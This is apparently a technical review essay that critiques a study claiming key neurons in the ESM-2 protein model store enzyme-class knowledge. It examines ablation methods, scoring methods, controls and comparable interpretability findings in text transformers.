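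Taking absolute values before adding over tokens would also break the tie. In the last layer of a model whose classifier reads only the start marker, for example, only one token's query matters. A key neuron there might have a gradient-times-activation product of 0.4 at one token and −0.3 at another, for a total of 0.1. Its query partner has a single product, also 0.1. With absolute values, the key neuron scores 0.7 and the query neuron still scores 0.1. In that layer, absolute values can raise a key neuron's score relative to its partner's but not lower it. Nori and colleagues' printed formula has no absolute values, but they don't say how they treated negative scores.

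The path the weights take from zero might matter too. Nori and colleagues describe the method as gradually changing one specific weight. If they varied each weight by itself, its score measures the effect of removing that weight alone. Because softmax is not linear, these effects needn't add up to the effect of removing the whole neuron, and the gap could differ between queries and keys.

Individual key and query neurons can also score differently because the rotary step guarantees only that matching pairs have equal total scores. Two key neurons might score 10 and −5 while the matching query neurons score 2.5 each, so both pairs total 5. A cut-off that keeps only very high scores would then keep one key neuron and no query neurons. The choice of axes within a pair is arbitrary, so we could rotate the pair to even out the key neurons' scores without changing what the model does.

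Nori and colleagues describe ablating an "input neuron of a linear layer", which, taken literally, would mean one coordinate of the hidden state that the key projection takes as input. Such a unit feeds every key coordinate in the layer and is not paired with any single query coordinate. But the total over all of a head's key weights equals the total over its query weights if we count biases and keep the signs.

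None of these explanations involves enzyme motifs. However, the equality holds only between queries and keys. No similar equality connects values and keys, so integrated gradients can rank values below keys for reasons that reflect how the model works.

### Key neurons without queries or values

In the heatmaps for the smallest submodels, neurons appear to survive only in the key projections. If none survive elsewhere, we can work out what each attention layer does.

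All query neurons are zero, so the dot product of any query with any key is zero, whatever the surviving key neurons output. Softmax turns these equal scores into equal weights, so every token attends equally to every token in the sequence. The layer then averages the values, which are also all zero, and multiplying that average by $W_O$ gives zero. The attention part of the layer therefore adds only the output projection's bias, a vector that is the same for every token of every protein.

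The surviving key neurons cannot affect the answer. We could zero them too, or replace them with a different set of key neurons, and the submodel would make exactly the same predictions. Keeping some neurons in the other projections helps only in certain combinations:

| Query neurons kept | Value neurons kept | What a head passes on | Can its key neurons matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Nothing | No |
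| None | Some | The plain average of the surviving value coordinates | No |
| Some | None | Nothing | No |
| Some, matching surviving keys | Some | An average weighted by the query-key scores | Yes |

The conclusion doesn't depend on the details of the ablation. Nori and colleagues report zeroing biases as well as weights, but the conclusion would hold even if the biases had been kept. Every token would then have the same query and the same value. The remaining keys could make attention uneven, but since the attention weights sum to one, a weighted average of identical values is still that value. The conclusion also holds whether a "neuron" in the heatmaps means an output coordinate, an input coordinate or a single weight, as long as all the weights in the value projections are zeroed.

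Such a submodel can't recognise a motif, because attention no longer moves information between tokens and the feed-forward blocks process each token separately. A classifier that reads only the start marker would give the same answer for every protein. One that averages over all tokens could respond to how much of each amino acid a protein contains, but not to the order of the amino acids, because ESM-2 uses position only within attention.

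The heatmaps do not quite confirm that no query or value neurons survived. In the caption, Nori and colleagues report that only the key projections seem to show any colour besides purple, which is a visual judgement. Each cell averages 200 adjacent neurons, with 1 for a neuron that survived and 0 for one that did not. A single survivor therefore gives a value of 0.005, which would be very hard to tell from zero by eye on a scale from 0 to 1.

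Quite a few neurons could go undetected this way. Queries and values make up two-thirds of the candidates, so one in 200 of them would amount to a third of the neurons in a 1 per cent submodel. Since those neurons would be spread thinly, many might still lack the partner neurons they depend on.

A key neuron matters only if a query neuron from the same rotary pair and at least one value neuron from the same head are kept with it. This rarely happens by chance when few neurons are kept. ESM-2 8M has 960 rotary pairs in its 120 heads. If we count each output coordinate as a neuron and keep a random 1 per cent, a rough calculation gives an average of about 0.06 pairs that meet these conditions, or one pair per 18 random submodels. If we keep 10 per cent, the average is about 28.

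Neurons chosen by score may cluster in a few heads, so the chance figures don't apply to them directly. But Nori and colleagues found that their two scoring methods gave identical accuracy at 1 per cent, as we would expect if neither set of surviving neurons had any effect. At 10 per cent, according to their main text, one of the methods left neurons in all three kinds of projection, so the keys may have had an effect.

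### Does more selective attention explain the result?

Nori and colleagues suggest that important key neurons make attention more selective, which is plausible in an intact model. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) proves that multiplying all the scores by a positive factor changes how concentrated attention is. In the three-token example, doubling the keys raises the first token's share from 0.665 to 0.867.

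But doubling the query has the same effect, so the argument gives no reason for keys to matter more than queries. At most, it gives a reason for query-key pairs to matter more than values.

It also can't explain the smallest submodels if only key neurons survived there. Attention would then be uniform, so those key neurons wouldn't be making it more selective.

The same problem affects the suggestion in the paper's conclusion that giving ESM-2 longer key vectors might improve enzyme classification. Attention takes the dot product of queries and keys, which must be the same length, so longer keys require longer queries. Any gain in accuracy therefore couldn't be attributed to the keys alone.

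A match between a particular query and a particular key can still be very important. Jedryszek and Crook examined the head in layer six that makes ESM-2 8M predict methionine, and found that blocking only its attention to the start marker did almost as much damage as removing the whole head. The prediction depends on the masked token's query matching the start marker's key.

The next experiment tested the query and key separately by swapping hidden states between runs with the mask at the first position and runs with the mask further along the protein. Swapping the start marker's hidden state, which produces the key, had little effect. Moving the masked token's hidden state, which produces the query, at layer six from a first-position run into a later-position run fully restored the methionine prediction. In this head, the query carries the information about position, while the key stays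 much the same.

The roles are reversed in the invented histidine example, where the key neuron responds to the motif and the query supplies a constant. Zeroing either the key neuron or the query's constant has the same effect on the histidine's share of attention. An ablation test would therefore give the same result whether the key neuron responded to the motif or supplied a constant while the query carried the information.

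## Whether selection scores and ablation tests identify stored knowledge

Nori and colleagues conclude that their two scoring methods "successfully identify knowledge neurons". This assumes that a high score marks a neuron that stores knowledge, and that the accuracy of the submodel left after ablation confirms it. Researchers have tested both assumptions far more thoroughly in text models than in protein models, with mixed results.

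### Influence without storage

Integrated gradients measures how much the probability of the correct answer depends on a neuron, which can be a lot even if the neuron holds no part of the answer. For example, in *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave Phi-1.5, a small language model, the false statement that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, then had it complete a sentence about the state's official language. It answered "English". When they set 12 neurons in the last feed-forward block to their average activations, it answered "Japanese".

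Those 12 neurons do not necessarily store anything about Kentucky. They seem to affect whether the model relies on its training or copies from the prompt. A score based on the probability of "English" could still rank them highly.

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) argues that supposed knowledge neurons can be of this kind. Balogh applied Dai and colleagues' scoring method to the last feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small, using 20 factual prompts, and listed the 20 highest-scoring of the block's 3,072 neurons for each prompt. Eight neurons each appeared in the lists for 16 to 19 of the 20 prompts. If the listed neurons stored particular facts, prompts about Paris, Jupiter and the symbol for gold should have produced different lists.

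Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 prompts (by up to 24.3 points), barely changed for two and fell by 2.1 points for one. Balogh's explanation is that these neurons push the model towards common words such as "the", so zeroing them lets the model output a fact that attention has already supplied.

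The rise is puzzling because zeroing one neuron alone should lower the answer's probability by that neuron's score. Either all 20 scores were positive and removing the neurons together had the opposite effect to removing them one at a time, or the ranking used absolute values and so included neurons that suppress the answer. Balogh doesn't specify how the ranking treated negative scores. If it used absolute values, the rise is much less surprising and is weaker evidence about Dai and colleagues' method, which selected neurons that favour the answer.

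The recurrence of the same neurons is the stronger finding. Dai and colleagues' paraphrase filter wouldn't remove them, because a neuron that scores well on every factual prompt also scores well on every paraphrase of one fact. The later work on Llama-2 discounted neurons that recur across questions, but Nori and colleagues' averaging favours them.

Balogh also looked for facts among the block's other neurons, adding up their contributions to the output from largest to smallest. The right word reached the top ten for 18 of 160 prompts. In most of these, the context tightly constrained the word, such as "second" after "300,000 km per", and none of the 15 prompts about capitals succeeded. But this result covers only the last layer of one small model. Meng and colleagues' causal tracing pointed to the middle layers for facts about a subject, so the facts could be stored earlier. Balogh leaves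 open whether the neurons that Dai and colleagues found in BERT store facts.

The size of a neuron's output is an even poorer guide than its influence. On the tokens that most strongly activate the block's control neurons, five of those neurons account for 54 per cent of the size of the block's output. Zeroing those five raised perplexity by only 0.2 per cent, while zeroing ten others that account for 23 per cent raised it by 1.3 per cent. The five mostly push the model towards common words it already favours.

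*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) similarly reports that, in five of the eight language models it examined, coordinates with extreme values on nearly every input favoured frequent words regardless of context. Such a coordinate would rank near the top by mean activation without holding any particular fact. This fits the weak effect of the most active neurons on facts in BERT.

### Unusually large key channels

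Attention keys are particularly prone to this problem. A language model that generates text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them, and engineers save memory by rounding the stored numbers to a few levels. In *KIVI*, a paper on this kind of rounding, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) plotted the stored numbers for Llama-2-13B and Falcon-7B. A few fixed coordinates, or channels, of the keys had very large magnitudes, while the values showed no obvious pattern of this kind.

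If all the channels of a token's key share one rounding scale, the small channels are rounded coarsely because the scale has to fit the large ones. In Llama-2-13B, giving each channel its own scale cut the average relative error in attention from 47.0 to 9.6. *KVQuant* (2024) found some unusually large channels in values too, though they were less extreme than those in keys. *OScaR* (2026) also reports large channels in keys and fairly uniform magnitudes in values.

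Selection by mean activation would pick these key channels first, regardless of their function. If a neuron is one output coordinate, the smallest submodels in the enzyme study kept about 58 neurons. ESM-2 8M has 120 heads, so one large key channel in every second head would fill the selection.

Part of a key channel's size comes directly from its projection weights. *VAR-Q* (2026) ranked key channels by the size of these weights alone in models that generate images and video. This recovered 35 to 42 per cent of the most extreme 1 per cent of channels, which is 35 to 42 times the rate expected by chance. For value channels, the same ranking achieved only five to six times the chance rate.

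*Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (Jin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports the large channels in queries as well as keys, and traces them to rotary position embeddings. GPT-2 and OPT, which don't use rotary embeddings, lacked the pattern. When the researchers replaced the largest query and key entries with an average while the model read its prompt, Llama3-8B's accuracy fell from 76.9 to 4.0 per cent on school mathematics problems, but only from 99.4 to 88.2 per cent on facts about cities. They conclude that the large entries help models use information in the prompt more than retrieve stored facts.

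As a control, Jin and colleagues replaced the smallest entries instead, and accuracy hardly changed. A fairer control would have changed other entries by a similar amount. When they replaced the largest entries, accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive or negative fell to 11 per cent or less. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so the models had probably stopped giving usable answers, which is a broader failure than misunderstanding the prompt.

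*Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (Jonasson, 2025) shows that the large entries tend to be in slow rotary pairs of coordinates that never complete a full turn within the model's context length. In one head of the language model Phi-1, a slow pair produced a large negative product for almost every query and key. At short distances, it lowered all the scores by nearly the same amount, which has almost no effect after softmax. At longer distances, it stopped the faster pairs, which repeat their rotation, from directing attention to faraway tokens.

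Only two of more than 800 tokens, an end-of-text marker and the first line break, had keys in this pair that matched the queries. These two tokens drew a large share of the head's attention. The pair therefore strongly affected where the head attended, but its effect depended on distance and formatting rather than on any fact.

ESM-2 also uses rotary embeddings, so it may have large query and key channels. In a protein of 600 amino acids, the four slowest of each head's eight channel pairs don't complete a full rotation. But Jonasson's derivation assumes that tokens attend only to earlier tokens, and ESM-2 attends in both directions. No one appears to have published the channel sizes for the enzyme model. If it has large channels, they could explain why value neurons dropped out first under mean activation. They wouldn't explain why keys outlasted queries, because Jin and colleagues found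 large channels in both.

A large key channel need not matter much to the attention score either. *Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression* (2026) points out that the matching query activation multiplies any error in a key channel, so the effect on the score depends on the size of both the error and the query activation.

### What removal and preservation can show

If a removal test shows that a model depends on certain neurons, those neurons may only help it choose between sources, as in the Kentucky example. The neurons in a submodel that fails a preservation test may still hold knowledge but receive the wrong inputs.

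Both tests need random controls that resemble the selected neurons as closely as possible. Tighidet and colleagues drew 100 random sets, each with the same number of neurons as the selected set and from the same block. In Phi-1.5, ablating the selected set switched the source of answers between training and the prompt more often than ablating about 99 per cent of the random sets did. The selected set ranked at only about the 91st percentile in Mistral-7B and the 92nd in Pythia-1.4B. A comparison with a single random set could easily have missed this difference between models.

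Changes like the one in the Kentucky example were rare. Ablation made Phi-1.5 copy from the prompt in 0.4 per cent of the cases where it had previously relied on training, compared with 0.2 per cent for the random control sets. Where its original answer had matched neither source, the figures were 2.5 and 0.3 per cent.

Researchers also have to test unrelated tasks, because a neuron that the whole model depends on will look important for any one fact. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes a benchmark that tests whether removing certain neurons erases a sequence the model has memorised. Removing the neurons one method selected, fewer than 0.5 per cent of the total, reduced memorisation accuracy by 60 per cent. But Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that every method on this benchmark had trouble erasing the target without also damaging other memorised sequences.

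In a companion benchmark, researchers insert a sequence by fine-tuning only a small set of weights, then check whether a scoring method finds those weights. Integrated gradients did well on this test, which supports using it. However, knowledge that researchers have confined to a few weights may be easier to find than knowledge that ordinary training has spread around.

*LACUNA* (2026) also fixes the storage location before training on the data. It criticises the alternative of judging a localisation method by its agreement with an attribution score. The two could agree and both be wrong. The same objection applies to Nori and colleagues' suggestion that their two scores may reach a consensus in the smaller submodels.

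Researchers should select neurons on one set of examples and test them on another. Otherwise, some neurons will be selected only because of quirks in the test examples.

### Choosing a replacement value

An ablated neuron still has to output something. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared four replacements: zero, the neuron's average, its most common value (which they call its peak), and values taken from other inputs. They ablated random neurons in four transformers, including the language model Mistral 7B and RoBERTa, a text model trained by masked prediction like ESM-2. Accuracy is the percentage of tokens predicted correctly:

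| Replacement value | Mistral, 50 per cent ablated | Mistral, 90 per cent ablated | RoBERTa, 50 per cent ablated | RoBERTa, 90 per cent ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 51.3 | 11.7 | 52.6 | 6.4 |
| Average | 49.7 | 10.8 | 51.1 | 10.5 |
| Zero | 48.0 | 9.5 | 48.7 | 11.2 |
| Values from random tokens | 26.1 | 7.4 | 24.8 | 7.6 |

The intact models scored 60.1 and 73.0 per cent. With half the neurons ablated, replacing their outputs with those from random tokens did far more damage than replacing them with any of the three constants, perhaps because random outputs add misleading signals as well as removing useful ones. The constants gave similar results because most of these neurons have outputs centred near zero. However, these neurons were coordinates of each head's output, after attention had mixed the value vectors, and key neurons can behave differently.

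Even a constant replacement can send a signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place any replacement value $v$ on a scale:

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

They compare pairs of statements, one true and one false, that are otherwise alike. Here $m$ is the midpoint of the neuron's outputs on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its output on the other statement minus its output on the current one. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal output, at 0 it has the same output for both statements, and at −1 it has its output for the other statement.

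Suppose a neuron outputs 6 for the true statement and 2 for the false one. Replacing its output with 4 removes the signal. Replacing it with zero gives $\lambda = -2$ on the true statement, which produces twice the normal signal for "false". On the false statement, zero gives $\lambda = 2$, which doubles the correct signal. The same ablation could therefore worsen the model's performance on true statements and improve it on false ones. Zeroing a key or query neuron in the enzyme model could also favour one class over another, depending on how that neuron normally behaves.

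Setting a key neuron to its average instead of zero can also help to settle a question that zeroing leaves open. In the invented histidine example, zeroing either the key neuron or the start marker's matching query coordinate cuts the histidine's share of attention from 36 to 1 per cent.

Suppose we replace the key neuron's output with its average over all tokens. The neuron then adds the same amount to every token's score, so it no longer affects the softmax, and the share again falls to 1 per cent. Replacing the start marker's query coordinate with its average over many proteins changes nothing, because in this example the coordinate is the same for every protein. Together, these results show that the key, not the query, distinguishes the motif. The rotary step makes this method only approximate, and it works best for coordinate pairs that rotate slowly. Nori and colleagues set weights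 and biases to zero, so their test couldn't separate the key's role from the query's.

### When other components compensate

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that after researchers ablate one attention layer in a language model, another can partly compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so encourages backup mechanisms.

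Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour after ablating single attention heads in several families of models. The compensation was incomplete on average and varied widely between prompts, sometimes exceeding the head's lost contribution. Part of it came from the final normalisation step, which rescales the hidden state, so removing one contribution can increase the effect of the others. Part also came from small groups of later neurons that normally counteract the head's output and stop doing so when the head is ablated.

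Ahmad and colleagues think this last mechanism explains most of what looks like repair. For example, one neuron might add 5 to the score of the right answer, while a later neuron always subtracts 40 per cent of whatever the first adds, so together they add 3. Removing the first neuron also stops the second from subtracting anything, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5. The second neuron is following the same rule as before, but the smaller drop makes it look as if the network has made up the other 2.

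They tested this on true and false statements in four language models, varying the signal from one or two important neurons and measuring how later units responded. Of 81 later units, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, with 52 opposing it and 16 reinforcing it. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the responses at strengths in between fairly well, which would be unlikely if the units only switched on after damage. But the researchers had chosen units whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the count doesn't show how common such units are in general.

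A removal test understates a neuron's contribution when other parts of the model compensate for its loss. Degenerate knowledge neurons have the same effect, since one set can substitute for another. A preservation test avoids part of this problem by removing the backups too. But in the enzyme submodels, the removals also gave the intact feed-forward blocks hidden states unlike any in training, and the blocks' response to them contributed to the accuracy that Nori and colleagues credited to the surviving attention neurons.

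### Double dissociation

Suppose removing some neurons lowers a model's accuracy on hydrolases from 90 to 50 per cent but leaves its accuracy on ligases at 90. The neurons may be specific to hydrolases, or accuracy on hydrolases may be easier to disrupt. If removing a different group of neurons lowers accuracy on ligases but not on hydrolases, the second explanation can't account for both results. Researchers call this pair of results a double dissociation.

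Rahman, Din and colleagues (2026), in *The FFN as a Key-Value Memory*, trained transformers on a synthetic task in which the input determines what the model has to compute. They identified separate groups of feed-forward neurons for sums and for maxima, and found a double dissociation when they ablated them. They also describe more general neurons that route information to these specialized groups. The task's operations are cleanly separated by design, which probably makes separate groups easier to find than they would be for enzyme classes. Also, a group of neurons that carries out addition isn't necessarily storing a fact or a motif.

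Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle tested whether a circuit found for one natural-language task could perform another (*Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*). Circuits for formal linguistic tasks did better on other formal tasks, but the researchers didn't find a single formal network distinct from the circuits for functional tasks.

Jin and colleagues found that disrupting the large query and key entries hurt tasks based on the prompt more than recall of stored facts, but the prompt tasks may have been more fragile to begin with. To rule this out, they would also need a disruption that mainly hurt factual recall. Nori and colleagues measured only overall accuracy across all six classes, so their experiment can't show whether any neuron is specific to a class, let alone to a motif.

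### What the enzyme accuracies show

The full fine-tuned model had an accuracy of 0.9131. The submodels did much worse:

| How the neurons were chosen | 50 per cent kept | 25 per cent kept | 10 per cent kept | 1 per cent kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.1798 | 0.0878 | 0.1866 | 0.1866 |
| Mean activation | 0.2850 | 0.2842 | 0.2889 | 0.2965 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.3550 | 0.3122 | 0.2890 | 0.2965 |

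The result with 50 per cent of neurons kept is the best evidence for Nori and colleagues' reading. On a test set of some 2,346 proteins, selecting neurons by integrated gradients gave about 833 correct answers, compared with about 422 for random selection. A gap that large can't be due to the choice of test proteins alone. Enough queries, keys and values remain for attention to keep working in part, so integrated gradients seems to have selected a better half of the neurons than random selection did.

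Even so, that submodel kept only about a quarter of the full model's accuracy above chance. Chance accuracy is 0.167 because there are six equally sized classes.

The steep loss makes sense because attention multiplies query coordinates by key coordinates, and each product is kept only if both neurons are. Keeping a random half of the neurons therefore keeps only about a quarter of the products, along with half the values. Keeping more query and key neurons and fewer value neurons would preserve more of the products. For instance, keeping 70 per cent of the query neurons, 70 per cent of the key neurons and 10 per cent of the value neurons also keeps half of the total, but preserves 49 per cent of the products.

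Nori and colleagues' selections at 50 per cent dropped more value neurons than query or key neurons. Some of their advantage over the random control could therefore come from the mix of projections rather than the choice of individual neurons. Testing this would require a random control that keeps the same number of neurons in each projection and layer as the selected submodel.

At the smaller sizes, the two random submodels have the same accuracy, 0.1866, although one keeps ten times as many neurons. This would happen if both assigned every protein to the same class and that class contained about 438 of the test proteins. The paper describes the six classes as roughly equal in size, or about 391 proteins each, so a class of 438 is plausible.

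The same explanation is harder to apply to the selected submodels. If 0.2965 were also the share of one class, that class would have about 696 test proteins, nearly twice the average. The random result of 0.0878 at 25 per cent, by contrast, is too low. It is about half the 0.167 that a model ignoring its input would be expected to score if the classes were equal in size.

So either the classes in the test set are far from equal, or some of the damaged submodels still respond to the sequence. They might respond to amino-acid composition, and the random submodel at 25 per cent might respond but usually wrongly. The class counts, or a table of the classes each submodel predicted, would settle this. Averaging the accuracy over the six classes would also help, because a model that always gives one answer would then score 0.167 however unequal the classes were.

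If a model that always chooses the largest class scores 0.2965, selecting neurons by mean activation did not beat that strategy at any submodel size, and selecting them by integrated gradients clearly beat it only at 50 per cent. With mean activation, accuracy also rises slightly as the submodel shrinks from 25 to 1 per cent, which is hard to explain if the removed neurons were supplying useful knowledge.

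Nori and colleagues suggest that the two methods may identify the same neurons as most important, which would explain why their results converge. At 10 per cent, however, the paper reports that the methods kept different mixes of neurons. Their accuracies differed by only 0.0001, less than one test protein would change the accuracy, so accuracy hardly depended on the mix at that size. At 1 per cent the results match exactly, as they would if only key neurons survived and had no effect.

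The simplest missing control is a submodel with no query, key or value neurons. If the selected 1 per cent submodels kept only key neurons, this empty submodel would also score 0.2965. The selected neurons would then have no effect, and the random submodel might score lower because the 19 or so value neurons it would keep on average give later layers a distorted fragment of their usual input.

Nori and colleagues don't report repeated runs either. The random accuracies range from 0.0878 to 0.1866 and don't fall steadily with size, so a different random draw might have given quite different results. With many draws at each size, they could have shown where 0.3550 falls in the range of random outcomes.

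They also calculated both scores on the same test set they used to measure accuracy. This is a bigger problem for integrated gradients, which uses the probability of each test protein's correct class, than for mean activation, which doesn't use the class labels. The most favourable result, 0.3550, is therefore the most likely to be affected. The effect may be small, since each score averages over the whole test set, but scoring the neurons on the training set would have avoided it. The random split may also have put closely related proteins in both the training and test sets, so accuracy could partly reflect recognition of familiar protein families.

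The paper is also inconsistent about how to read integrated gradients. According to its background section, a knowledge neuron will have a low integrated-gradients value, but in its methods section, a large effect on the output indicates a knowledge neuron. The advantage over random selection at 50 per cent suggests that the experiment used the second reading.

Nori and colleagues ranked query, key and value neurons together, then inferred the importance of keys from which neurons survived. None of their submodels allowed a direct comparison of the three projections. They could have tested the projections themselves by removing the same number of neurons from one projection at a time and comparing the damage with that from removing many random sets.

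## Which parts of a layer hold knowledge when they are compared

Nori and colleagues' ranking left out feed-forward neurons, but some studies of text models test both attention and the feed-forward block on the same facts or skills, and a few separate queries, keys and values. Their results differ on which block matters more, partly because the studies remove different things.

### Training a mask to remove chosen facts

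In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) searched GPT-2 for a small set of weights whose removal would make the model lose chosen facts and as little else as possible. They took the facts, in sets of 11 to 40, from WordNet and ConceptNet, two databases of relations between words and concepts. A typical prompt was "A house is a ___", with "building" as the answer.

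Instead of scoring weights one at a time, the researchers learned the whole selection by gradient descent. Each weight keeps its trained value but gets an adjustable number $l_i$, which a sigmoid function with added noise turns into a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds 0.5, the mask removes the weight. A hard cut-off has no useful gradient, so the method runs the model with the on-off mask but passes gradients back through the smooth score. Training adjusts only the numbers $l_i$, to minimise

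$$\lambda_1 L_{\text{suppress}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{facts}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{text}} + \frac{\lambda_4}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(l_i)$$

The first term is small when the damaged model's predictions for the chosen facts are close to uniform, with no answer strongly favoured. The next two are small when its predictions for other facts and for ordinary text match those of the intact model. The last term penalises masks that remove many of the $n$ candidate weights, and the constants $\lambda$ set the balance between the terms.

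The masks covered only the upper half of the layers, because masking the lower layers too did more damage to other facts. For comparison, the researchers removed random weights, matching the share that the trained mask took from each part of each layer. They also trained masks that had to remove whole neurons. In GPT-2 small, perplexity changed as follows, averaged over seven WordNet sets:

| Removed from the upper layers | Chosen facts (162.4 before) | Other facts (73.2 before) | Ordinary text (37.7 before) |
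|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 per cent of weights, by trained mask | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| 1.4 per cent of weights, at random | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| 4.7 per cent, as whole neurons, by trained mask | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| 4.7 per cent, as whole neurons, at random | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

The trained weight mask was far more selective than the random one. Masks over whole neurons also suppressed the chosen facts, but they damaged the model's knowledge of other facts more than random removal did. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that superposition is the reason.

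However, GPT-2 small predicted these facts poorly even before the mask removed any weights. The right answer ranked about 45th on average among the words the model could have produced. The mask also removed 1.4 per cent of the roughly 42 million candidate weights in the upper six layers. That is nearly 600,000 weights, a large number for WordNet sets of at most 19 facts each.

The effect was also weaker when the wording changed. For the three sets that the researchers rephrased, removal raised perplexity by 105 to 409 per cent with the prompts used in training, but by only about 15 to 28 per cent with 20 other phrasings (492 to 916 points, from an average starting perplexity of about 3,231). Either the mask mostly removed the model's ability to complete one particular sentence, or the model already predicted the facts so poorly in the other phrasings that removal could do little further damage.

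A test on multiple-choice questions gives somewhat better evidence. The researchers removed the weights for facts behind 363 CommonsenseQA questions, then trained the model on other questions from the benchmark. When they trained only a new answer layer, accuracy on the 363 questions fell by 14.4 percentage points, compared with 3.2 points after removing random weights. When they used LoRA, which trains small additions to each layer, accuracy fell by 4.0 and 1.8 points respectively, a difference of about eight questions.

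### Where the removed weights were

The weight masks for GPT-2 small were densest in the attention part of layers seven and twelve. Within attention, the value matrix was consistently denser than the query and key matrices. This is nearly the reverse of the enzyme result, where value neurons dropped out first.

The "densest" component is the one that loses the largest share of its own weights. Each feed-forward block in GPT-2 has twice as many weights as the attention part of the same layer, so it can lose more weights and still have a lower density. Layers seven and twelve are also the first and last layers that could be masked, so the first peak might have moved to layer five if the researchers had started there.

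No mask removed a complete row or column of any weight matrix, so every neuron kept some of its connections. Bayazit and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that an intervention has to switch off whole neurons. Their result therefore concerns scattered weights and doesn't identify any key neurons or value neurons. The enzyme heatmaps might also concern scattered weights, if what Nori and colleagues call "neurons" are really single weights.

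When the researchers had to remove whole neurons, the masks became much denser in attention and in the feed-forward block's second linear layer, which contains the value vectors that Dai and colleagues edited. So even with the same model, facts and training objective, the masks can concentrate in different parts of the transformer layer depending on the unit removed.

A more basic reason not to treat the masks as maps of where facts are stored is that they depend heavily on the random starting point. Masks trained for the same facts from different starting points shared only about 3.7 per cent of their combined weights, whereas true maps should largely agree. Masks for different sets of facts shared almost as much, about 3.6 per cent, although they had the same random seed, which may have increased their overlap. A model seems to have many nearly separate sets of weights whose removal has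 much the same effect.

These sets still tend to fall in the same kinds of component, and often in the same attention heads. The finding about value weights is therefore more stable than any one mask, but it may show where knowledge is easiest to suppress rather than where the model stores most of it.

### Neurons that push towards the answer

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, attributed a model's answers to individual neurons. They studied GPT-2 Large and Llama-7B on questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They used only questions for which the model ranked the right answer in its top ten.

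Their definition of an attention neuron follows from the formula for a head's output. Let $w_c$ be the weights that compute value neuron $c$, and $o_c$ the row of the output matrix $W_O$ that this neuron multiplies. The neuron's contribution to token $i$ is then

$$\Big(\sum_t a_{it}\,(x_t \cdot w_c)\Big)\, o_c$$

Like the contribution of a hidden neuron in the feed-forward block, this is a fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends on the input. An attention neuron in this study is therefore a value neuron together with its output weights. Keys and queries appear only inside the attention weights $a_{it}$, so the method can't credit them separately. Yu and Ananiadou call $w_c$ the neuron's "subkey", although it belongs to the value projection.

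To score a neuron, they compared the log probability of the answer with and without its contribution. If $h$ is the hidden state before adding the contribution $v$, and $w$ is the answer, the score is

$$\log p(w \mid h + v) - \log p(w \mid h)$$

They computed these probabilities by feeding the vectors straight into the model's output layer, as if no later layers existed. The scores for each block, summed over its neurons, depended on the type of answer:

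| Model and block | Languages | Capitals | Countries | Colours | Numbers | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, attention | 6.7 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| Llama-7B, feed-forward | 2.5 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-2 Large, attention | 7.3 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| GPT-2 Large, feed-forward | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

Attention contributed more for languages and countries, and the feed-forward block contributed more for numbers. But these are net totals, which include many neurons that make the right answer less likely. If we count only the neurons that help, the feed-forward block contributes more, with totals of 69 to 91 in Llama-7B against 25 to 32 for attention. Neither total is obviously the right measure of which block holds more knowledge.

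In their main ablation, Yu and Ananiadou zeroed the 200 highest-scoring attention neurons and the 100 highest-scoring feed-forward neurons for each question. The probability of the answer fell by 99.2 per cent in GPT-2 Large and 99.6 per cent in Llama-7B, compared with 0.14 per cent when they zeroed the same number of random neurons. The text of an appendix gives slightly smaller falls (98.7 and 97.1 per cent), but the appendix's table agrees with the main result.

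The fall is very large, but the researchers ablated both kinds of neuron together, so we can't tell which block caused it. They also tested the neurons on the same question they used to choose them, with a score that measures how much each neuron promotes the answer. Random neurons are a weak baseline. A stronger one would be neurons that contribute just as much to the output but promote other words.

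A smaller test came closer to that comparison. In Llama-7B, removing the ten highest-scoring feed-forward neurons cut the answer's average probability from 21.5 to 9.2 per cent, while removing the ten most active ones raised it slightly, to 22.9 per cent. This is further evidence that selecting neurons by activation is a poor way to find those that support an answer.

### Attention may carry what the feed-forward block supplied

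Yu and Ananiadou also searched for earlier neurons that activate the high-scoring ones. They call these "query neurons", although the neurons are not outputs of the query projection. Those that activate the high-scoring attention neurons were mostly hidden neurons in shallow and middle feed-forward blocks. Zeroing 1,000 of these feed-forward neurons per question reduced the answer's probability by 95 per cent in both models, compared with about 1 per cent for random neurons. When the researchers translated these neurons' output vectors into words, few had any visible connection to the answer.

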